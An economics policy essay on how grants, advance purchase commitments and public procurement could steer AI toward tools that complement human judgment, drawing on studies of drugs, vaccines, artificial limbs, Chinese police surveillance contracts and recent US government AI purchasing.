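Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Young researchers, who should be the cheapest to attract to a new subject, may need secure jobs as well as long grants to attempt anything difficult.

Companies also seem to respond more to public research when they expect the policy to last. *Driving Innovation* (Zhang and Popp, 2026) studied patents for electric vehicles and batteries at more than 4,000 firms in 19 countries between 2010 and 2021. Public research money, fuel-economy standards, financial incentives and adoption targets each increased patenting. Long-term targets strengthened the effects of research money and standards but weakened the effect of short-term price incentives. This is probably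 because a firm has more to gain from building on public research if it expects the product to have buyers in ten years.

A target like the one for electric cars, which officials can count, would be difficult to write for AI because economists do not agree on which AI tools make human judgment more valuable. A promise to buy tools that meet a measured standard might work better.

Political support can also disappear. ARPA-E has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009. Those projects produced at least 173 companies that have raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors, according to a National Academies review described in E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Some of those companies would presumably have found investors anyway. Still, President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate the agency or deeply cut its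 funding, and Grist reports that one of his budget requests would have shrunk it by almost half. Scientists deciding whether to spend a decade on a new subject have good reason to worry about such cuts.

### When governments targeted AI

Liu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on AI itself. They collected AI patents and national AI policies from 42 countries and tracked individual inventors before and after their governments adopted a policy. They compared these inventors with those in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did.

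After a policy began, inventors filed more novel patents, whose text had little in common with other AI patents of the time. These patents were more likely than others to become breakthroughs, but also more likely to receive no citations at all. The inventors' overall productivity, measured by the number of patents and how often later patents cited them, kept growing, but more slowly than in countries without a policy. After three years their relative productivity began to recover, especially for breakthrough patents. A government that evaluated its programme after two years could easily cancel it just before the benefits arrived.

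The policies combined project grants with scholarships, computing facilities, research networks and ethical guidance, so the study cannot isolate the effect of grants. The results also varied by country. Both novelty and productivity fell in many European countries, and Liu and colleagues suggest that regulation and guidance may have left inventors less room to experiment. Their evidence on American patents is closer to a test of research funding. Patents that acknowledged government support tended to be more novel, but most funded projects did not lead to breakthroughs.

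The study also measured novelty rather than usefulness to workers, so an original way of replacing radiologists would count as much as an original way of helping them. The results suggest that governments can get inventors to explore, but leave open whether governments can steer them in a particular direction.

### What a grant programme for human judgment would fund

Acemoglu and colleagues want grants for research on how to design AI that supports sound decisions and helps people learn. They point out that some combinations of people and AI outperform either alone, while others do worse than the person or the AI would alone. Researchers could run trials to find out when people should follow or overrule a system's advice, and design interfaces that show how uncertain the system is. They could also build tools for supervising AI agents, such as software that picks out the few steps among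 thousands that a person needs to check.

Developers already have some reason to pay for research on whether their tools improve people's decisions, since customers want tools they can trust. But a company has little to gain from publishing a trial in which its AI assistant made nurses' decisions worse, and its competitors would learn from the trial for free. So independent trials with published results are probably the best use of public money in this area.

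Public programmes in this area have been small. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on the safety of learning systems, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The project supports research on keeping AI systems under human control, which overlaps only partly with helping people make better decisions at work.

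Success could also reduce the demand for human judgment. Suppose a grant leads to a version of the AMT Assistant that reliably shows when it is unsure, which happens on one repair in ten. Technicians can concentrate on that repair, so maintenance should improve, but the airline has also learned that it can give the other nine to novices. A tool that lets one person supervise fifty AI agents instead of ten keeps more of the agents' work under human control, but the employer then needs only a fifth as many supervisors. The case for funding supervision tools is therefore much stronger for people who care about control than for those who care about jobs.

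### Three billion dollars and 740 billion

The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is "surely enough money to move the needle". Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, roughly 250 times the government's annual spending on AI research.

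This ratio is a poor measure of how much influence public research can have. Capital spending pays for assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment, and some of it is unrelated to AI. The data centres will also run other companies' products, including assistive ones. The federal figure covers AI research for many purposes, from defence to medicine, and only part of that research concerns human judgment. It would be better to compare public and private spending on assistive and supervisory tools, but companies do not report that spending separately.

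The gap makes it unrealistic for the government to change the industry's direction by outspending it, especially if that means training its own frontier models. But research on how people work with AI needs much less computing. Its main costs are researchers and the time of workers who take part in trials, and it can often use models that companies have already built.

If Congress moved a tenth of the $3 billion to this research, the research would get $300 million a year, which is within the range of ARPA-E's past budgets (around $200 million to $450 million). Each row of the table shows what $300 million would buy, at prices found in other fields, if all of it went to one use.

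| Use of $300 million | Price in the original study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving established scientists 30 per cent towards a new subject (Myers) | $4 million each | 75 scientists |
| Training new researchers (Dugoua and colleagues) | $3 million to $6 million per dissertation | 50 to 100 dissertations |
| First grants to small companies (Howell) | Up to $150,000 each | At least 2,000 grants |
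| Basic research that leads to private patents (Azoulay and colleagues) | $10 million for 2.7 patents | 81 patents |

AI researchers probably cost more, because companies with very large budgets compete to hire them. Even at twice these prices, a programme of this size could support a substantial research field within a decade. Its influence on the largest developers would depend on whether they could profit from the field's discoveries.

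## Guaranteed buyers and the size of the market

A research grant pays for work whether or not anyone wants the result. A government can instead promise to buy a product once somebody has made it, or change the rules so that more people will buy it. Developers then bear the risk of failure, and officials don't have to guess which of them will succeed. There is good evidence, mostly from medicine, that such demand changes what companies develop.

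### Ageing patients and new drugs

Showing that large markets cause invention is hard, because good inventions also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the American population. They sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated how much people of each age spent on each category in the late 1990s. They then held these spending patterns fixed and let only the number and income of people in each age group change between 1970 and 2000. The resulting "potential market" for each category could not grow just because a new drug was better than the old ones.

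As the baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, companies introduced fewer new drugs for the conditions of the young and more for those of the middle-aged. Acemoglu and Linn found that when a potential market grew by 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 per cent. The number of drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States market rose by 4 to 6 per cent. Actual sales also grew by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in the potential market. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to sales, though the effects look implausibly large when compared with potential market size alone.

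Later estimates are lower. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and two co-authors put the elasticity of new drugs with respect to revenue below one half. In a market of average size, one more new drug requires an additional $1.8 billion in revenue over the life of the patent.

New active ingredients are real inventions, and companies seem to have started work on them 10 to 20 years before the customers appeared. They could do this because the number of 40-year-olds today is a good guide to the number of 60-year-olds in 20 years. A government's promise to keep buying something is a much less dependable guide to future demand.

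### Vaccine policy and clinical trials

Between 1986 and 1993, three American policies made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. A compensation fund protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits, health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. The policies aimed to increase the use of existing vaccines. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, asked whether they also led companies to develop new ones. She compared the six diseases with up to 26 others that the policies did not affect.

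Each affected disease gained 1.2 to 1.3 new clinical trials a year, on top of the 0.5 a year it had averaged before. For each extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on trials. After seven years, regulators were approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each disease.

Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal trials or patents, which come earlier in development. This suggests that companies mostly finished vaccines already within reach. But she could easily have missed an effect on early research, because her patent data end in 1996, only three years after the flu policy, and the estimates are imprecise. Company patents rose by about 0.2 a year for each affected disease, compared with an average of 0.27 across all diseases, but the increase was not statistically significant.

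Much of the new development had little social value. Finkelstein concludes that for most of the six diseases, the new vaccines only took sales from existing ones. For one disease, however, the new vaccines were worth more to society than the extra vaccinations the policy was meant to achieve. In *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla found a similar pattern after Medicare began covering prescription drugs. Companies developed more biotechnology products for the elderly, but mostly for diseases that already had several treatments.

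A government can enlarge a market without paying high prices. China's national insurer negotiates large price cuts on innovative drugs and in return covers them for many more patients. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared new drugs with vaccines, which the policy did not affect, and found that the policy added 0.56 clinical trials per disease per year.

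A policy that mainly speeds up late-stage development might be enough for many assistive AI tools, though not for a malaria vaccine. The AMT Assistant, for example, needs repair cases, a good interface and trials with technicians more than it needs new science. The greater risk is that developers would respond by making several near-copies of a tool that already sells.

### What the vaccine donors promised

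An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a stated standard. Its main purpose is to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for research and built a factory, a large buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each unit. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none.

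The first such commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), written by three of the economists who helped design it, describes how it worked. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran the programme from 2009 and bought vaccines for up to 73 low-income countries.

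Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. In return, they received a subsidy on their first sales. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a company's share of the $1.5 billion fund depended on how many of these it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million.

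Linking the subsidy to capacity mattered. If the donors had added a fixed amount to the price of each dose, a company with no competitors could have built one small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

To qualify, a vaccine had to meet minimum technical criteria called the Target Product Profile. The recipient countries also paid a small part of the price. Kremer and colleagues argue that such payments are a useful test when a product is far from ready, because nobody may want it even if it meets every technical criterion.

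### Did the promise create the vaccines?

By 2018, the programme was reaching nearly half of the children it was meant for. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines have saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, so the number of lives saved by the commitment itself is unknown.

The promise can't have caused most of the original research. When the donors made it, a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, and vaccines covering the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Yet speeding up research was the first of the programme's four objectives, according to the MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* reports modest benefits to research. The programme proved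 that a large market existed in low-income countries, and existing suppliers developed new versions of their products for that market. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 at about $2 a dose, but its development had also received substantial grants.

The evidence that the commitment increased supply is better. Pfizer and GSK expanded their factories partly because of it, and the evaluation concludes that it shortened the shortages that followed. Kremer and colleagues compare the programme with Gavi's purchases of rotavirus vaccine over a similar period, which had no advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This is a single comparison between two different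 vaccines, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the commitment.

Critics also argued that the donors paid too much, since $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the companies would probably have taken less, because both kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90. They reply that the donors didn't know this in advance. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price had even a 4 per cent chance of driving the companies away. But this argument depends on vaccines being worth far more than they cost, which is much less certain for a typical AI tool.

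### Artificial limbs in two wars

Drug and vaccine studies show that demand affects how much companies develop for a disease. A government that wants AI to complement human judgment also needs to influence the product's qualities. *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Clemens and Rogers, 2023) provides the closest evidence on this, from American patents for artificial limbs during the Civil War and the First World War.

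About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the Civil War with an amputation, and the government offered each of them an artificial limb. A board of physicians decided which models were good enough, and the soldier chose from the approved makers. The government paid a fixed $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and makers generally could not charge the soldier any more. The payment covered only about three-quarters of the pre-war cost of a leg and two-thirds of the cost of an arm, so makers had to find cheaper methods to earn a profit.

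By the First World War, military doctors had much more say over which artificial limb a soldier wore. They wanted veterans back at work and cared less about comfort. Some recommended toughening the stump by pounding it on a hard surface. Clemens and Rogers do not know the exact terms on which governments bought limbs in this war, but the most common type of American military contract at the time was cost-plus. These contracts reimburse the supplier's costs and add a profit, so the supplier has little reason to economise.

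Clemens and Rogers read about 1,200 patents closely and recorded what each one emphasised, such as low cost, simple construction or comfort. They used these records to train a machine learning model that classified about 750,000 medical and mechanical patents from 1840 to 1940. Compared with patents in other fields, the number of artificial limb patents more than tripled during the Civil War and doubled around the First World War. The number of American limb makers grew from 5 in 1859 to at least 17 in 1865.

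The table shows how the share of limb patents emphasising each quality changed from before each war.

| Quality emphasised | Civil War, US | First World War, US | First World War, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | +15 points | +8 points | +3 points |
| Simple construction | +24 points | +4 points | +23 points |
| Comfort | +15 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Attachments for work, such as hammers and welding tools | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |

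During the Civil War, inventors concentrated on making artificial limbs cheaply. Their average emphasis on cost, simplicity and adjustability more than doubled, from a base of 16 per cent. The shift was larger for arms than for legs, which is consistent with the low payments having caused it, since the payment for an arm covered less of its cost. Clemens and Rogers reject the alternative explanation that limb-making was simply a young industry due to become more efficient, because the leading maker's patents went back to 1846 and emphasis on production methods had changed only gradually in the 1850s.

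Comfort also became more important in the Civil War, despite the pressure on costs. Most approved limbs were free to the soldier, so makers competed mainly by offering a limb he preferred. In the First World War, doctors chose the limbs, and inventors paid less attention to comfort and more to attachments for work. The American increase in work attachments is only marginally significant, but the British patents show the same pattern.

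Clemens and Rogers compare only two wars, so they cannot separate the effect of the contracts from everything else that changed in fifty years. British patents also moved strongly towards simplicity in the First World War, which low fixed prices may not explain. The results on comfort and work attachments are plausible mainly because they match what historians know about the people who were choosing. Better incentives also did not guarantee a good product. After the Civil War, veterans could take either a replacement limb or cash, and the overwhelming majority took the cash.

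If the same holds for AI, it matters a great deal who chooses the tool and what the price covers. A hospital manager might favour software that gets through more scans, while a radiologist might favour software that explains its results or is pleasant to use. A low fixed price for the software would encourage its maker to produce it more cheaply, but if the price covered the whole reading, including the radiologist's time, the supplier would have a reason to use less of that time.

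### When public contracts discourage new products

In most public purchasing, officials describe what they want and often buy from whoever offers the lowest price. *Public Procurement Can Hinder Innovation* (Krieger, Pruefer and Strecke, 2024) reports that price was the only criterion in 63 per cent of the tenders that firms in Germany won between 2012 and 2019. The study linked these tenders to a survey of German firms and followed the same firms over time. When a firm had won a price-only tender in the previous three years, its sales of new or improved products were 10.6 per cent lower and its sales of established products 3.2 per cent higher.

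These firms also saved 4.7 per cent less through new production methods, whereas the limb makers had invented cheaper ones. This is probably because firms have little reason to redesign a product that a tender describes exactly. Krieger and colleagues note that firms often find better production methods while developing new products. The Union army let makers submit their own designs and paid any maker whose limb passed. Another possible explanation is that some German firms bid for routine public work because their new products were already selling badly.

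Arrieta Vidal and Zavala (2026), in *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, studied whole sectors of the German economy. When public contracts in a sector rose by one standard deviation, the share of its firms introducing a product new to the market fell by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 16.2 per cent. The association is small and statistically weak. They found it for supplies and services but not for construction, and suggest that detailed specifications are responsible. In medical equipment, for example, they report that specifications favour products that are easy to certify over those that diagnose better.

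Asking for innovation does not necessarily solve the problem. Arrieta Vidal and Zavala cite Czarnitzki and colleagues (2020), who found that even contracts meant to encourage innovation led mostly to incremental improvements. They also cite Howell and colleagues (2025), who found that American defence awards open to any idea increased patenting and commercial use, while awards for a specified technology tended to lock the military in to existing suppliers.

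Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo (2025), in *Public procurement as an innovation policy*, reviewed the economic research and concluded that buying innovation can be an effective policy, but that the evidence is not yet solid. One open question is whether a government that pays for research should also promise to buy the resulting product. Some European programmes pay several companies to develop prototypes and then hold a separate competition for the purchase, which lets newcomers compete but leaves the developers without a guaranteed customer. Belenzon and Cioaca (2026), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, examine the link between guaranteed demand and companies' own research.

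### A sample commitment for radiology

A commitment to buy AI that complements human judgment should therefore specify a result and leave the design to the developer. Suppose a group of public hospitals wants software that helps radiologists find lung cancer on chest scans. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Term | What the hospitals promise or require |
|---|---|
| Price | $12 a scan for the first 10 million scans, and at most $4 a scan afterwards |
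| Duration | Eight years, under a contract that the hospitals cannot cancel if the software keeps passing |
| Shares | A supplier's share of the 10 million scans depends on how many hospitals it agrees to equip and train |
| Test | Radiologists using the software must do better than radiologists alone and better than AI alone |
| Cases | The hospitals collect new scans after the supplier has submitted its final version |
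| Choice | Radiologists choose among the products that pass, and their department pays part of the price |
| Retesting | The hospitals repeat the test every year with new cases |

The hospitals would need a single score that counts both missed cancers and false alarms. They might decide that missing a cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, and publish this weight in advance. Setting it is an act of judgment in Agrawal and colleagues' sense, because no amount of data on scans can determine how much harm each mistake does. If H is the score of radiologists alone, A the score of AI alone and T the score of the two together, the product passes when

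T − max(H, A) > m,

where m is a minimum improvement that makes the purchase worthwhile. Requiring T to be greater than H alone would not be enough. If the software were much better than the radiologists, they could pass by agreeing with everything it said.

The vaccine programme used a promise of factory capacity. Here, shares are based on equipment and training instead, because software is easy to copy and the bottleneck is more likely to be connecting it to hospital systems and teaching people to use it.

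The test would also be expensive. Suppose radiologists with the software find 90 per cent of cancers, AI alone finds 87 per cent, and they disagree on 9 per cent of the cancers. The hospitals would need about 800 scans of people with cancer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If five in every thousand people screened have cancer, the hospitals would have to collect 160,000 scans or use a test set with an unusually high share of cancers, which might make radiologists more alert than they are at work.

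### How a supplier could game it

The easiest trick might be to make the AI worse on its own. Suppose radiologists alone find 80 of every 100 cancers, the supplier's best system alone finds 92, and radiologists using it find 91, all with the same number of false alarms. The product fails because radiologists using it find fewer cancers than it finds alone. The supplier then removes the software's access to patients' earlier scans, which radiologists can still see. Now the software alone finds 82 cancers and radiologists using it find 88, so it passes. Hospitals buy this version, and their radiologists find four fewer of every 100 cancers with it than the failed version would find on its own.

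To prevent this, the hospitals could set A using the best autonomous system available from any supplier. This would not catch a supplier that kept the world's best system to itself. It would also make the promise less valuable to developers, because a company starting work today would not know what it had to beat in three years. A fixed benchmark would give developers more certainty, but it could require the hospitals to buy software that had become worse than a cheaper autonomous product.

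A supplier that ran the trial could also make the radiologists look worse without help by recruiting inexperienced ones or giving them too little time. The hospitals should choose the radiologists themselves, give them the same time with and without the software, and leave several weeks before anyone sees the same scan again. They should also limit how often a supplier can retake the test, since a product with no real advantage will eventually pass by luck.

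Suppliers can also game the system before or after the test. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with products close to completion may lobby for specifications that favor them and exclude rivals. A supplier whose software is good at finding small nodules might press for a test with many of them. After passing, it could switch to a cheaper model, or change the screen so that radiologists need one click to accept the software's answer and ten to disagree. A supplier that knew when the yearly tests were coming might be able to hide such changes, so hospitals would also need to check the version that radiologists use every day.

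Even if a product passed the trial fairly, supporters of human judgment might not get everything they want. If the software let each radiologist read twice as many scans, hospitals might hire fewer of them. Radiologists could also lose control despite a good average score, if they rarely noticed when the software was badly wrong. The hospitals could test this separately by inserting false recommendations into some trial cases and requiring radiologists to catch a minimum share of them. If AI alone became better than any combination of radiologist and software, no product would pass and the hospitals would owe nothing. That would protect patients from paying for human involvement that made their diagnosis worse, but leave radiologists without the support that the commitment was supposed to provide.

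## Government as a buyer of AI

The best evidence on how a public buyer can influence AI comes from Chinese police forces' purchases of facial recognition systems. The suppliers get access to huge amounts of video of people's faces, which they could hardly get elsewhere.

### What police data did for Chinese AI firms

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether working for the police helps a firm develop products for other customers. A police contract takes up engineers who could be working on other products. But the firm may reuse data from the contract, or an algorithm trained on it. For example, software that tracks a suspect across street cameras has a lot in common with software that tracks a shopper around a store.

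The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese firms that develop facial recognition. They matched these firms to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. The contracts rarely state how much data a firm will receive, so the researchers inferred it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person in the prefecture, an administrative area below the province. They classed a contract as data-rich if its prefecture had more cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce if it had fewer.

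Beraja and colleagues used a triple-difference design to isolate the effect of the data that firms get through police contracts. They compared firms before and after their first contract, firms with and without a contract at a given time, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. The before-and-after comparison would not be enough by itself, because firms that are about to grow may also be better at winning contracts. Comparing data-rich with data-scarce contracts cancels out the benefits of any police contract, such as money and reputation. The remaining difference should be the effect of the extra data, provided that data-rich contracts don't differ in other important ways.

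Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a difference equal to 20.2 per cent of what firms had typically released before their first contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use. The two groups had not been diverging before the contracts. The result held without Beijing and Shanghai, and also without contracts from a firm's home province, where political connections might have helped.

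Data explained only part of the increase. Commercial releases also rose by about 5.8 products after a data-scarce contract, although this figure is less certain because it does not account for other differences between firms. The study also counts products without measuring how useful they were, and the program that sorted them by intended customer was only about 72 per cent accurate. Even so, the study is unusually direct evidence that a government can affect which AI products firms develop, including products it does not buy.

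### What the police wanted

The police were buying tools of political control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that prefectures bought more facial recognition for their police in the quarter after protests and other unrest. To check that unrest was the cause, they also looked only at unrest that local weather helped to predict, and found a somewhat larger effect.

The purchases seem to have helped curb unrest. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely, but this effect was about a quarter weaker where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, and about half as strong where they had also bought more cameras. AI bought by other local agencies, such as schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better government in the prefectures that bought AI.

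Suppliers benefited too. Firms whose first police contract followed a period of high unrest released about 10 more products over the next two years, around five of them commercial, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other AI firms showed no sign of losing out.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The technology apparently replaced some patrol officers and complemented the officers who analyse its output. Officers could presumably switch the system off, so the police may have kept control of it while using it to take control away from everyone else. A policy meant to keep people in control of AI therefore has to specify which people should have that control.

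### Public money in hospitals and schools

Acemoglu and colleagues want American governments to use their buying power to encourage AI that complements human judgment. They propose starting with health care and education, which employ many people whose work requires judgment and depend heavily on public money. Government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023. Public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools and 39 per cent of spending on colleges and universities.

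These figures overstate the government's power as a buyer of software. Medicare pays a hospital for treating a patient, but the hospital chooses its own software. Thousands of school districts also choose their own. To influence developers, the government would have to attach conditions to its money or persuade many separate buyers to ask for the same thing.

The US government has used payments to speed the adoption of a technology before. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals payments for using electronic health records and later penalised those that did not. Acemoglu and colleagues report that use of these records rose from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, writing in Health Affairs in 2017, compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with those that were not. Annual growth in adoption rose from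 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, but only from 0.1 to 3.3 points among the others.

Electronic records spread quickly, but doctors did not find them easy to work with. In 2016 Christine Sinsky and colleagues reported in the Annals of Internal Medicine on 57 American doctors observed for a total of 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 per cent of their office day face to face with patients and 49 per cent on electronic records and desk work. Those who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night, mostly on the records. The study has no comparison with doctors using paper, so it does not show how much of this burden the software caused. But the government had paid hospitals to use certified software and record particular information with it. The payments did not depend on whether doctors had more time to think, so suppliers had little reason to compete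 on that.

HITECH also mainly encouraged hospitals to adopt a technology that already existed. For AI, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) could pay for care by nurse practitioners and other non-physicians who use AI tools. This could encourage developers to make tools that need a practitioner, because those tools would help their users earn fees. They would have this advantage over tools that work alone only as long as the programmes refused to pay for care by AI alone.

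### A model of paying for human-centred AI

Naudé and Dimitri (2021), in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, make a broader case for using public purchasing to steer AI. They use "human-centred AI" to mean systems that follow ethical principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Many organisations have published such principles, but developers lose little by ignoring them, so Naudé and Dimitri want governments to make following them profitable.

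In their model, a firm considers developing an AI product that would earn it revenue R if it worked. Spending C on research gives a probability of success

π(C) = a(1 − e^(−bC)),

where a is the highest probability that any amount of money can buy, and b determines how quickly spending gets the firm there. The firm chooses C to maximise its expected profit, Rπ(C) − C. The first dollar of research is worth spending only if abR is greater than 1. Otherwise the firm does nothing, even if society would benefit from the product.

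A public buyer now offers to pay p if the firm succeeds and a smaller sum q if it tries and fails. The firm keeps its product and can still sell it to others. The firm now invests if ab(R + p − q) is greater than 1, and its best total research spending is

ln(ab(R + p − q))/b.

The firm's research effort depends on the bonus for success, p − q, and not on the two payments separately. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. The product would earn $20 million, a is 0.8, and b is 0.05 per million dollars.

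| Bonus for success | Firm's research spending | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% |
| $30 million | $13.9 million | 40% |
| $80 million | $27.7 million | 60% |

The model so far could apply to paying for any invention. Ethics enters when the buyer chooses among firms. The buyer scores each proposal's ethical quality, and a higher score improves the firm's chance of being chosen. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that firms will then invest in ethical features as well as in making the product work.

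The equations prove less than this, because they assume that money spent on ethical features raises the chance of technical success as much as any other research spending does. A firm would therefore do best to put its whole research budget into ethical features, since they also make the buyer more likely to choose it. More realistically, some of these features would cost money without making the product more likely to work. The firm would then add them only as long as the better chance of being chosen was worth more than the cost. Its incentive would remain, but would depend on how much the buyer cares about ethical features and how well it can judge them.

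Naudé and Dimitri recognise that judging is hard. They ask buyers to require ethical design at every stage, encourage firms to cooperate, open products to outside scrutiny, give suppliers good access to data, and keep records for audits. Buyers would then have to test the result, for example by hiring outsiders to look for flaws, and keep testing because AI systems can change after purchase. This requires government staff who understand AI. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and propose a federal AI unit to advise other agencies.

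Their preferred method is the European Union's pre-commercial procurement, which pays for competing prototypes but keeps the eventual purchase separate. Among their examples, five European hospitals used it to develop an AI system for monitoring intensive care patients remotely, and Danish hospitals used it to develop a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet light. Other customers also bought both products, but the examples don't show that the method made the products more ethical. The robot also does its work without a person, so a project can count as human-centred without complementing anyone's judgment.

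Naudé and Dimitri also argue that this method would avoid harmful products, because public authorities define the need and follow the mission of the state. The Chinese police are a counterexample, and Naudé and Dimitri themselves cite an early version of the study of police data when they recommend giving suppliers more data. In a later chapter in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) again use a simple model to argue for public purchasing.

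### What Washington asks for

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memorandums to federal agencies, one on using AI and one on buying it. When AI is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, agencies must test the system beforehand, train its operators and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and they do not cover national security systems. They govern how an agency uses AI, so a supplier could satisfy them without changing its product.

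The purchasing memorandum also tells agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. This protects privacy, but it prevents suppliers from benefiting from that data as Chinese firms did, unless an agency consents. An agency with valuable data could therefore offer its consent in return for a tool designed around its staff.

President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tried to influence the models more directly. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. But it also told officials to let suppliers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents, such as a model's standing instructions or the results of the supplier's own tests. The budget office's guidance that December likewise asked mainly for documentation and a way for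 users to report problems. A company could therefore comply without retraining its models. OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, but they also had commercial reasons to look fair, so the tests are weak evidence that the order changed their models.

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed how the military could use Anthropic's models. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and said it had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve it.

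On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

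OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The published terms allow the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore weaken the restriction by changing its own policy. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems and have its staff involved.

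The two sides in this dispute mostly fought over the contract and the safeguards around the model. Anthropic had already built a separate version for national security agencies, Claude Gov, which it said was less likely to refuse to work with classified material. Government demand can therefore change how a model behaves, at least in a version for one customer. But none of these episodes shows a developer adding a new capability for supporting human judgment to its general model at the government's request, and the government had not really asked for one.

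### When a government buyer has leverage

Developers care more about a buyer that provides a large share of their sales. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, more than a hundred times as much, so it could afford to lose the contract. The threat to its other business was more serious, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, which suggests that they wanted the government as a customer for reasons other than immediate revenue. A government is likely to have more influence over small companies that make specialised tools, since one public contract could be most of their income.

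A government agency with a small budget can still attract developers by offering data they can't get elsewhere. Chinese firms could use police video to build products for much larger markets. American public hospitals and schools hold records of how professionals handle difficult cases, which a developer would need to build something like the AMT Assistant. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has decades of patient records from its own hospitals. If patients' privacy could be protected, the department could give developers supervised access in exchange for tools that help its doctors with hard diagnoses. Like the publicly funded repair cases, these records could also help a developer replace the experts, so the contract would have to limit how the developer reused them.

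The buyer also needs a specification it can test. A police force can check whether software recognises a face, and a hospital can run a trial like the one in the radiology example. Neutrality is much harder to test, which may be why the guidance on the 2025 order relies so much on documents. A requirement that AI "supports human judgment" would be just as hard to test unless the buyer named the decision, the people making it and the expected improvement.

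The buyer also has to want people to stay in control, even though that may cost it money or limit its power. A hospital under pressure to cut staff may prefer software that lets it employ fewer radiologists, even if its tender asked for software to support them. A ministry that wants to watch its citizens will use its budget and data to do so. Laws requiring human oversight can constrain such buyers, but a government can also relax the rules it writes for its own purchases.

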